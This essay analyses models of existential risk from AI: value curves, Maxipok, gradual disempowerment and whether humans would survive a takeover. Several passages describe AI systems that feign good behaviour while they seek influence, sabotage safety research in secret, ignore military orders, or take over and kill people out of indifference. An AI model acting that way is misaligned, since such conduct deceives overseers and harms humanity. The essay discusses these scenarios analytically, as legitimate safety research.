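The fraction need not be near a half, even if the survivors live well. Suppose AI systems keep eight billion people comfortable on Earth at about today's level of value and do nothing worthwhile elsewhere. The curve becomes a flat line at $v_0$, and if this future lasts as long as the one it replaces, it is worth $v_0/\bar v$ as much. The size of the loss depends on how valuable the future would otherwise have been, even though the survivors' daily lives are the same in every case. Almost nothing is lost if humanity would never have risen far above its present level, but almost everything is lost if the average future century would have been a billion times as valuable as this one.

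AI rule could also lengthen the curve by preventing wars and pandemics that human governments would have allowed. A world that produced 40% as much value per year but lasted three times as long would produce 20% more value in total. If the AI systems also had good lives, counting those lives would raise the total further.

### Separating the chance of catastrophe from the value of survival

Real actions often affect both the chance of a catastrophe and the value of the future if none occurs. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects by comparing an action $x$ with a baseline $b$, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The action's overall impact is

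$$\Delta EV_x=(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b).$$

They call $(P_x-P_b)K_b$ the action's existential impact and $P_x(K_x-K_b)$ its trajectory impact.

In their example, Strong World Government, advanced bioweapons will soon allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone. If countries form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the government would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If a future in which humanity survives without such a government is worth 1, the expected value is $0.99\times1=0.99$ without the government and $1\times0.95=0.95$ with it. The existential impact is $+0.01$ and the trajectory impact is $-0.05$, so the government makes things worse. It would have to remove more than five percentage points of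 risk to be worth having.

That verdict depends on the danger lasting for only one century. Suppose instead that bioterrorism brought a 1% risk of extinction every century without the government, and that all other dangers together brought 0.1% with or without it. In the constant-risk model from *High risk, low reward*, the future would be worth about 90 centuries without the government. With it, the future would be worth 95% of 999 centuries, or about 949. The government would then be far better than no government, despite the permanent 5% loss. The example shows that reducing existential risk can make the future worse, but not how often it does.

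Because MacAskill and Assadi measure value relative to a guaranteed catastrophe, their formula also leaves out anything that makes a catastrophe less bad. This matters if there are survivors. If $L$ is the expected value of the future after a catastrophe, the overall impact becomes

$$(P_x-P_b)(K_b-L_b)+P_x(K_x-K_b)+(1-P_x)(L_x-L_b).$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI systems take over and preserve only 2% of the future's value. Changing their design so that they preserved 8% instead would add $0.1\times0.06=0.006$ to expected value, as much as cutting the chance of a takeover by about 0.6 percentage points. An endpoint model would show no improvement, since a takeover would be just as likely and would still be an existential catastrophe.

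### Maxipok needs two clusters

Someone following Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, would form the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example. A 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe, so only the lower risk of extinction would affect the decision.

MacAskill and Assadi turn the rule into a testable claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in its existential impact. For instance, an action that achieved 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

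Dichotomy would support this claim. On their definition, every outcome people can bring about falls into either a nearly worthless cluster or a very good one. They add that people must be able to change the odds of landing in the nearly worthless cluster, and that differences within a cluster must be very small compared with the gap between the two. If these conditions hold, almost all the good anyone could do for the long run would come from making the very good cluster more likely.

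There are serious arguments for Dichotomy, although it seems implausible at first because a permanent dictator could direct civilisation towards anything from the best possible future to the worst. These arguments lead to different conclusions about whether comfortable survival without control belongs in the low cluster or the high one.

#### Convergence on good societies

Bostrom suggests, in effect, that any civilisation able to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will eventually achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape. This could happen if future people work out what is right and do it.

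They might also work it out and not care. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would change his mind could make sure he never heard them. Evolutionary pressure might push every society in the same direction, but people who understood that pressure could coordinate to resist it, and a secure dictator would not be subject to it.

An economic version of the argument is stronger. Suppose people's preferences have the form $U=f(x)+g(y)$, where $x$ is spending on themselves and $y$ is spending on moral goals. If $f$ levels off while $g$ rises steadily, sufficiently rich people will spend nearly all their extra wealth on moral goals, even if they care about them only slightly. But some selfish desires may never level off, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. Competition for status can also consume any amount of wealth when everyone wants to be the richest.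 People's moral goals may also be mistaken, and they could fill the universe with, for example, temples to a god who doesn't exist.

After a loss of control, any convergence would have to come from the AI systems, because human moral progress would make little difference to a civilisation that humans couldn't steer. An AI system with fixed and mistaken goals is much like the dictator who doesn't care.

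#### A ceiling on value

Near-best futures would be easy to reach if value had a low enough ceiling. One version of this view takes the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives and applies a function that levels off:

$$V=f\Big(\sum_i v_i\Big).$$

If $f$ is the hyperbolic tangent, which never exceeds 1, a total of 3 units of wellbeing gives a value of 0.995 and a total of 6 gives 0.99999. Doubling the wellbeing hardly matters. (Ord's curve can't represent this view, because the value of a moment depends on how much wellbeing there is at all other times.)

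A ceiling on value has some appeal. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, with little suffering and a thriving natural world. Most people wouldn't give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling also avoids the conclusion that we should make enormous sacrifices for a tiny chance of enormous value.

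But the ceiling has to be low enough that most surviving civilisations come close to it, and high enough that the world isn't already there. A ceiling also makes today's choices depend on irrelevant facts, such as how happy people were in ancient societies. If there are very many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and the curve is almost a straight line over so small a range. Someone who believed in a ceiling would then make much the same choices as someone who didn't.

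MacAskill and Assadi's most serious objection is about suffering. Even if there is a limit to how good the future can be, there doesn't seem to be a limit to how bad it can be, since a world of torture ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Roughly $10^{22}$ star systems are within reach, so if one happy solar system is already close to the upper limit, a universe devoted to suffering could be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of such a universe would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and extinction would be preferable on this view. One commenter on the EA Forum doubts that vast numbers of people would go on living terrible lives if they could choose to end them. That is reasonable for people who are free to choose, but people under hostile AI rule might not be.

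If the value of the future has a low ceiling and hostile rule is unlikely, comfortable survival without control could belong in the high cluster, because eight billion people living well might already achieve most of the possible value. Dichotomy would then be true, but Maxipok would give little reason to prevent the loss of control.

#### The best uses of resources

MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources "valorium". For a hedonist, it might be the kind of computation that generates the most pleasure per joule. On the view they call Extremity of the Best, near-optimal uses of resources are more than a thousand times as valuable, on average, as the other good uses likely to occur. If so, almost any future without valorium is nearly worthless compared with the enormously good future of a civilisation that makes it.

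The arrangements of matter that people are likely to create matter more here than the full range of possible ones, nearly all of which may be worthless. General Motors makes working cars even though nearly all possible arrangements of matter are not working cars.

The evidence from human experience is weak and points in both directions. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. People also seem to prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and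 a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. This suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known, though they may be failing to imagine how good it would be. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right because nobody has observed such experiences.

If Extremity of the Best is true, eight billion comfortable people would have almost no value compared with a universe of valorium, whether or not they were in control. A human government that settled for ordinary happiness would waste nearly as much value as an AI system that kept humans the way we keep pandas. Control would matter mainly because whoever has it decides how to use the rest of the universe.

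### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, some groups might produce it while others don't. Different groups could settle different star systems, and if distance makes each system easy to defend, the initial division might last. The future could then achieve any share of the possible value, depending on how much the groups that produce valorium control. Individuals could also split their own resources between valorium and other things.

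The same is true of humans and AI systems. AI systems that took over might leave humans 1% of the star systems within reach, or $10^{20}$ of them, which would be enough to make every person unimaginably rich. If the AI systems wasted the rest and value grew in proportion to resources, 99% of the possible value would still be lost. A bargain that left humans 30% would be a large improvement and would take the outcome well outside the low cluster.

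A reply on the EA Forum is that division could make the total more predictable. If ten groups each had an independent, even chance of using their equal shares well, there would be about a one-in-three chance that humanity used either at most 30% or at least 70% of its resources well. With a million such groups, the share would almost always be within a fifth of a percentage point of 50%. People could still change this more predictable total, because division only removes the effect of luck. Anything that raised every group's chance from 50% to 51% would raise the total by about a percentage point, and the groups would probably share many of the values of the few powers that began settling space.

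Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good the best uses of resources are. Averaging a two-cluster distribution with others that lack those clusters generally leaves plenty of probability in the middle. Suppose someone is 80% confident in Dichotomy and thinks the stakes are similar whether or not it is true. An opportunity to make the future 1% better that exists only if Dichotomy is false would still raise the future's expected value by 0.2%, as much as multiplying the chance of survival by 1.002.

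This changes if far more value is at stake when Dichotomy is true, since even a small chance of its truth could then dominate. Arguing for this requires comparing amounts of value across moral theories, perhaps by assuming that they all agree on how bad it is to stub a toe. On that scale, much more is at stake under a theory on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than typical ones than under a theory on which they are ten times better. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that still more is at stake if they are a hundred thousand times better, and one could go on to ten billion. Unless one's confidence falls as quickly as the numbers rise, the most extreme theories dominate and the expected value grows without limit. Anyone who distrusts that conclusion should also distrust the argument for giving Dichotomy extra weight.

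### How much of Maxipok survives

One could try to defend Maxipok without Dichotomy by claiming that only catastrophe makes a difference in the very long run. MacAskill and Assadi reply that dictatorships and flawed AI rule would then fade away too, so the only thing left to protect would be the survival of some civilisation started by humans. An AI takeover that killed everyone might be acceptable by that standard. They also think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

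Cotton-Barratt objects on the EA Forum (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*) that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't sensibly be called false. Any heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, and it should be judged by whether people would do better with another one. This is a fair reply to Strong World Government, a single invented case. He also says that MacAskill and Assadi suggest other things to work on but don't argue that people who pursued them would do better than people who followed Maxipok.

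Cotton-Barratt finds their version of Dichotomy implausibly strong and offers a weaker one, which says that most of the things humanity could lock in, if they have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best outcomes, would leave a world less than 10% as good as one without the lock-in. He accepts exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. If he is right, Maxipok would still be a good guide to many decisions, because most harmful lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes. But he presents this as an intuition, and nobody has a list of possible lock-ins to check it against. His claim holds for comfortable survival without control if the future would otherwise have averaged more than ten times today's value, but not if humanity would have stayed near its present level.

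Another commenter on the forum defends Maxipok by arguing that the United States, China and Russia could agree not to end the world more easily than they could agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. But this argument applies mainly to preventing extinction, and Maxipok covers much more than that.

Maxipok is most reliable for measures that affect the long run almost entirely by making catastrophe less likely, such as deflecting an asteroid. It is least reliable for measures that reduce a risk by making some arrangement permanent, such as a world government, or an AI system that nobody could remove, built to protect humanity from every other danger. Evaluating these measures requires at least a rough estimate of how much the arrangement would reduce the future's value, and comparing probabilities of catastrophe doesn't provide one.

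A curve of value over time has limits too. Ord says his framework doesn't cover parts of morality that don't depend on value, such as personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. The curve can include everything wrong with losing control if the loss is bad only because of its consequences, but if it is also bad in itself, someone has to decide how much a year of self-government is worth and add that to $v(t)$. The curve also doesn't show whether people could still take back control, and losing that chance might not affect its height until long afterwards.

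## The case for modelling it as a transition in which humans lose influence

Whether people can take back control depends partly on what their institutions still need from them, and those needs can change for decades before anyone is worse off. A transition model tracks changes in who does the work, who collects the income, and whom a government has to please, and how each change affects the others.

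### Earlier accounts of slow catastrophe

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter they first presented in 2016, complain that research on existential risk concentrates on single events that could kill everyone directly, such as a nuclear war or a hostile superintelligence. Humanity might also reach the same outcome slowly, or through several problems that look minor on their own. They adapt a formula from disaster studies:

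$$\text{existential risk}=\text{hazard}\times\text{vulnerability}\times\text{exposure}.$$

A hazard is an outside source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society more likely to give way, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. For a pandemic, these might be the virus, public distrust of health authorities, and crowded airports. Multiplying the three is only schematic, since nobody has units for them, but it shows how halving a hazard can achieve nothing if vulnerability doubles in the meantime. For example, AI surveillance might help police stop a terrorist from engineering a virus, but it could also help a totalitarian government identify people to arrest, or help one nuclear power find another's hidden weapons.

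The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a more detailed account for AI in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he doubted that a catastrophe would begin with a malicious system taking its creators by surprise. The problem in the first part of his story, which he calls going out with a whimper, is that machine learning works best on goals people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. As AI becomes more capable, it improves these measures without achieving what people wanted. Police systems reduce complaints by suppressing them, and AI advisers manipulate investors into believing that their money is changing the world. People fix such problems for a while, but the fixes eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand that work to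 AI as well, with another measurable goal.

In the second part, "going out with a bang", some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training might favour them, because doing well on the training objective is a good way to gain influence. They behave well as long as doing so helps them gain influence. Once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, these systems have less reason to cooperate. A war or a cyberattack could then set off what Christiano calls a "rapid phase transition" to a much worse world. It could also happen quietly, when generals issue an order and find that the automated army ignores it. The slow loss of influence therefore makes the sudden one more likely, and an analyst who estimates their probabilities separately could easily miss this.

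### Why institutions have served people so far

Christiano's story assumes that developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues tried to do without that assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if AI improves only step by step and no system tries to seize power. Their argument consists of six claims:

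1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some outcomes that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
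5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so when one stops serving people, the others are more likely to.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues use "explicit alignment" for the influence people have through votes and purchases, and "implicit alignment" for the influence they have because institutions need them. A ruler who needs soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. A government that wants tax revenue needs a population healthy and educated enough to earn money. Nobody designed these dependencies as safeguards, and they are easy to overlook because no large institution has ever run without human labour.

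Replacing workers directly removes implicit alignment and also weakens explicit alignment. A consumer boycott only hurts a company if the boycotters have money to spend, and most people get theirs from wages. Voters need to understand something of what their government is doing, which is harder if AI systems draft laws, advise politicians on which ones to pass and interpret existing law. Citizens could keep all their formal rights while those rights had less and less effect.

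The fourth claim is easiest to see in companies that profit from addiction. A gambling firm already earns more if it finds its most compulsive customers and sends them offers late at night. Some employees will refuse to do this, do it badly or tell a journalist, whereas an AI system that maximises revenue might do it without mistakes and without alerting anyone.

History only partly supports implicit alignment. Slave economies depended completely on human labour and treated the labourers appallingly. A ruler who needs people's labour has a reason to keep them alive and working, but this does not give them freedom unless they can withhold that labour. The argument is strongest for societies in which workers can strike, emigrate or vote, and weaker as a general claim that institutions have stayed humane because they depended on people.

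### From the workplace to the state

To see how one change could lead to the next, suppose a country produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so it collects 18 units from wages and 8 from profits. Workers supply about 69% of its revenue.

AI systems then become cheaper than people at most jobs. A firm that keeps its staff has to charge more than its rivals, so firms automate even if their owners would rather not. Output triples to 300, but wages fall to 30 and profits rise to 270. At the same tax rates, the government now collects 9 units from wages and 54 from profits. Its revenue has more than doubled, and workers supply only a seventh of it.

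This government could easily afford to support everyone, but it has less reason to. A general strike, which would once have stopped almost all production, would now cost the government a seventh of its revenue if the machines kept running. Cheap electricity for data centres may bring in more tax than better schools would. If AI also replaces officials, police and soldiers, the government no longer needs many citizens to help run the country or put down a revolt.

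Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and can neglect people they hardly tax. The comparison supports only a tendency, since there are exceptions such as Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A country that had strong democratic institutions when it automated might also remain democratic, although Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries and army.

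Culture could change too. In the past, societies whose customs left people unable to work or raise children tended to lose out to others, which limited how harmful a successful culture could be to its own members. With AI doing the work, a society could adopt such customs and still grow. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch. If the public came to see human decision-making as slow or a security risk, voters would let firms and ministries make more decisions without people. The government would then need its citizens even less, and the process would repeat.

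### Comfortable people with a shrinking share

The process could leave people rich or destitute. If $Y$ is the economy's output and $s$ is the share that people control, then people control $sY$. In relative disempowerment, $s$ falls while $sY$ stays the same or grows. Suppose output grows by 5% a year and the human share, initially 100%, falls by 3% a year. After fifty years people control 22% of the economy, but they have two and a half times as much as they started with. Anyone who looked only at living standards would see improvement and miss the loss of control.

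Relative disempowerment could become absolute if humans' share of output kept falling faster than output grew. It could also happen if AI businesses needed land and energy and bid up their prices until people couldn't afford food or housing. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost this much influence to cattle on an industrial farm.

These totals don't show how people divide $sY$ among themselves, so a 22% share could belong to eight billion people or to a few hundred. Relative disempowerment also doesn't guarantee lasting comfort. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a much bleaker commentary on the same argument, argues that people would voluntarily hand over more and more power even if every AI system served its user, and that humanity probably wouldn't survive the result for long.

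### Kasirzadeh's path to a breakdown

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also thinks an existential catastrophe could build up gradually, but through a different process. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, the risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions interact and wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

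The smaller disruptions include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, which researchers usually classify as ethical or social risks of AI. For instance, after years of convincing fake videos, people might ignore official warnings, while unemployment strained public budgets and repeated cyberattacks damaged the power grid. A country could cope with any one of these problems. But if a long blackout followed, the government might be unable to pay for repairs, and the public might not believe its instructions. Neighbouring countries in the same condition couldn't help much.

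Kasirzadeh's account connects concerns that two groups of researchers often see as separate. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries about existential risk differed from the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of the harms Gebru studies could help cause the catastrophe Hinton fears.

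Kasirzadeh's account differs less from earlier work than the contrast with Ord suggests. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's description of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", but Ord also counts slow processes, and the decisive event could come at the end of an accumulative process. Lost resilience also doesn't explain why the survivors of a collapse would never rebuild.

Her process ends with institutions that no longer work. In the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, institutions might work better than ever, keeping shops full and the power supply reliable, while people have no say over them. Humanity could quietly survive this. A measure that prevents one outcome could make the other more likely. For example, a government worried about collapse might automate its power grid and food supply to keep them running through strikes, pandemics and civil unrest. This would make the country more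 resilient, but its people would lose some of the leverage they had from being needed.

### Would AI that serves people protect them?

Several critics doubt that everyone could lose control if AI systems faithfully served their users. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a forum post from August 2025, argues that human wages may disappear, but people will still own capital by default, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to capital and therefore to people. If they do earn wages, competition may drive these down to little more than the cost of running the systems, because more are easy to make, and governments can tax the rest. People would also remain the customers for the culture AI produces. On this view, $s$ stays close to 1, but a small minority may own nearly all of that share.

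The post's author also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who lead the dominant countries and AI companies could lose power. With truthful AI advisers, they would know where competition was taking them and would have strong selfish reasons to make a deal. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

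A commenter on the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion from companies today. Most shareholders have little idea what their companies do but still receive the profits. If companies run by AI behaved the same way, shareholders would get very rich. The commenter asks for a story, even a caricature, in which each step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems whose values no human endorses, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. A co-author of the paper replied that serious disempowerment seemed possible even if none of the commenter's assumptions failed completely, and expected AI rights to be the first weak point. That is a sensible place to look, because if AI systems could own what they earned, income would no longer have to end up with people.

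Another commenter questions what it means for AI to serve someone faithfully. If people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't supply it, which the commenter calls the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". Someone might prefer not to think about the distant future or question a cherished belief. An AI that respects this follows their wishes, even if they end up miserable. Developers could build AI that gives more weight to what people would want after careful reflection, but they would then be deciding which preferences count, and the AI would be steering its users. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on which of these two kinds of AI people imagine when they suppose alignment is solved.

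Even excellent advice might not prevent humans from losing influence. A truthful adviser could tell each of two rival firms that rapid automation will eventually disempower both their owners, but that a firm that slows down alone will go bankrupt. To slow down together, the firms need an agreement they can enforce. This may be feasible for two governments or five companies that deal with each other repeatedly, but it is much harder for thousands of firms in many countries.

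*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also tries to make the opposing case as convincing as possible. It describes a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and AI systems that don't seek power but also pursue worthless goals of their own. People who deploy these systems gain an advantage over people who refuse. Those who profit adopt ideologies that justify this, such as the belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives them a little value and diverts more than 99% of its effort to its own ends. Nobody dies, so even the elites have only weak selfish reasons to stop it.

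The author considers this story coherent but unlikely on such a scale. Radical cultural change has often depended on older generations dying, which may no longer happen. It would also take few resources to assign millions of AI researchers to correct the faults. If they were sincere, they would probably make AI more faithful. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Slightly unfaithful AI might therefore not last long enough for the slow process to finish.

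The critics have a good case against the claim that every human would lose control, but a much weaker one against the claim that most people would, as some of them acknowledge. The post describes the process as "much more convincing" as a way for most people to lose power while the owners of capital and AI keep it.

### Would people notice and resist?

A slow process should also be easier to stop than a sudden one. The 2025 post suggests leaving much of the work until the problems appear, when people will understand them better and have powerful AI to help. The incentive to act would grow as more people lost out.

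Christiano gives reasons to expect a late response. There may never be a moment when most people agree that something has gone badly wrong, because many of them really are getting richer and the early signs resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. A country that slows down on its own may fall behind economically and militarily. If people are good at correcting small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one that would frighten them into doing more. Waiting is also harmful in a way specific to this risk, because people are meanwhile losing the influence they would use to respond later.

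Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed argument for resistance in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which appeared in August 2026. He argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues both make society far too passive. He objects that they assume AI will keep advancing and spreading without interruption, and that they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that would slow it. He also thinks they contain too little about how people interpret a new technology, organise against it and fight over it.

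Jedlička points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. Recent examples of resistance include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to corrupt training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters over the use of AI. He expects some people to become attached to AI companions and defend them, and others to rebel because they feel AI threatens their freedom. Conflict between these groups could change how AI develops. Differences between countries could also change it, since European labour protections, Communist Party control in China and lighter regulation in America are likely to produce different rates of adoption.

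Resistance might even come before the technology it is meant to stop. Jedlička argues that the expectation of superhuman AI could provoke a political upheaval that redirects or prevents it, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity, to distinguish it from the expected technological singularity.

His point about feedback can be made more precise. Suppose that each unit of economic influence people lose costs them $a$ units of political influence, and each unit of political influence they lose costs them another $b$ units of economic influence. An initial economic loss of $x$ then grows to

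$$x\,(1+ab+a^2b^2+\dots)=\frac{x}{1-ab}$$

as long as $ab$ is less than 1. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, the total loss is only a third larger than the initial one. If both are 0.9, it is more than five times as large, and if $ab$ reaches 1, the loss keeps growing until something else stops it. Strikes, protests and new laws would make $a$ and $b$ smaller, and could make one of them negative if an economic loss provoked people into gaining political power. It isn't enough to show that the economy and the state affect each other. The outcome depends on how strongly they do, and nobody has measured that.

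Jedlička's examples are less reassuring than his theory. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed their scripts, and automation would remove that kind of power. Resistance therefore looks most promising while people are still hard to replace. Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-run security apparatus to contain a later revolt, and Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

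Jedlička's complaint about assuming uninterrupted progress applies best to another model he discusses, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which explicitly assumes no outside disruption apart from limited resources. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on AI eventually replacing most human work. A ten-year pause would delay that and might give people time to prepare, but it wouldn't refute the argument. Jedlička argues well that there are many more possible futures than the gradual accounts describe, but he doesn't show that disempowerment is rare among them or offer a way to tell when one social mechanism would outweigh another.

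Other recent work tries to fill in the missing mechanisms. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes short-sighted policymaking as one of them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) starts with individuals, who can be disempowered in a particular situation if relying on a chatbot distorts their view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own. Deferring to the chatbot doesn't count by itself, since people often defer to doctors and mechanics without being worse off. Individual disempowerment matters to the larger process because people need sound judgement to notice what is happening to their institutions. The same paper predicts that most people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone, so those who lose out early may blame other workers.

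Sienicki and Sienicki add that every decision along the way could be reasonable in itself. Each hospital that lets AI allocate its beds may save lives, but together these hospitals remove the staff who knew how to challenge the allocation. But the theory is immature. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Without one, two people could disagree about whether AI had helped a ministry's officials or displaced them.

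### Why a single-event model can be misleading

A transition model can also change the probabilities in an endpoint model. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate humanity's chances by considering four ways it might survive. Technical limits might prevent dangerous AI, society might ban it, AI might turn out to have harmless goals, or people might become able to control it reliably. In their model, humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. With an even chance of failure at each stage, the risk is $0.5^4$, or about 6%.

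Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that this is incomplete. If technical limits ruled out superintelligence, people could still install weaker AI throughout banks, armies and government departments, and make them all fragile at once. So reaching one of the four safe outcomes wouldn't end the danger. If there were still a 10% chance of an accumulative catastrophe after any of them, the total risk in the example would rise from 6% to nearly 16%.

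She compares this kind of risk to a financial crisis. Banks' cash reserves shrank over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortfalls didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system looked sound until reserves were too low to absorb a shock. Similarly, an AI accident may not frighten people into acting in time. Accidents may do little visible damage while society is still resilient, and by the time one does serious damage, it may be too late to act. A regulator who deliberately allowed accidents in order to win support for a ban would also be using the victims as a means to an end.

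Caution about each new system may not help either, because the risk from any one of them can be tiny. Suppose 10,000 separate decisions to deploy AI each carry a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. A regulator who judged them individually could approve them all, since the benefits of each would seem far larger than the risk, but together they would carry a risk of about 9.5%. The precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should avoid choices with a serious enough chance of disaster, doesn't specify whether to judge the decisions separately or together. Vredenburgh expects politicians to focus on the short term, as they have with climate change.

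## Would humans survive a loss of control?

An extinction-only model would be good enough for planning if everyone died soon after people lost control, whether that loss took a day or decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think everyone would die, and they argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at everything. Some researchers who worry just as much about an AI takeover think many people would survive one.

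### Why a takeover might kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to be indifferent to people, not to hate them. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to how people treat orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their forests to use the land.

MIRI's *The Problem* describes three ways in which AI systems' indifference to people could be fatal. The systems could take the air, water, sunlight and food that people need and use them for something else. They could get rid of people as potential rivals, since a species that has built one superintelligence might build another with different goals. Self-replicating factories could also give off enough waste and heat to make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

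In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that AI systems could take energy from Earth's living things as well as the Sun, as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than it took to collect. He also thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all closely enough to stop them from building a rival. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. If that is right, people would be dangerous mainly to AI systems that were still fairly weak.

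Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in scattered places under very different conditions, so some might survive even an unprecedented global disaster. This is a good reason to doubt that a war or a pandemic would kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to expect survivors if industry overheated the whole planet.

### The sunlight argument

Some people who favour rapid AI development reply that the solar system is enormous, so superintelligent AI would have no need of Earth. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers by working out what sparing Earth would cost. Suppose AI systems surround the Sun with solar collectors. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the share of sunlight that reaches it is

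$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\left(\frac{6.4\times10^{6}}{2\times1.5\times10^{11}}\right)^2\approx4.5\times10^{-10}.$$

If AI systems left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, they would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of their energy. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but being rich isn't enough to make him want to.

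One argument that AI systems would keep humans alive is that they could gain from trading with us. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

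But this calculation assumes Sylvania will continue to exist, and doesn't compare trading with Sylvania to taking its land. Suppose people could use the sunlight on a field to make goods worth $1 to an AI system, while the system could use the same sunlight to make goods worth $1,000. Nothing people made there could compensate the system for leaving them the field. Yudkowsky gives the examples of horses, some of which went to glue factories once cars had replaced them, and Native Americans, whose land could be worth more to Europeans than their labour.

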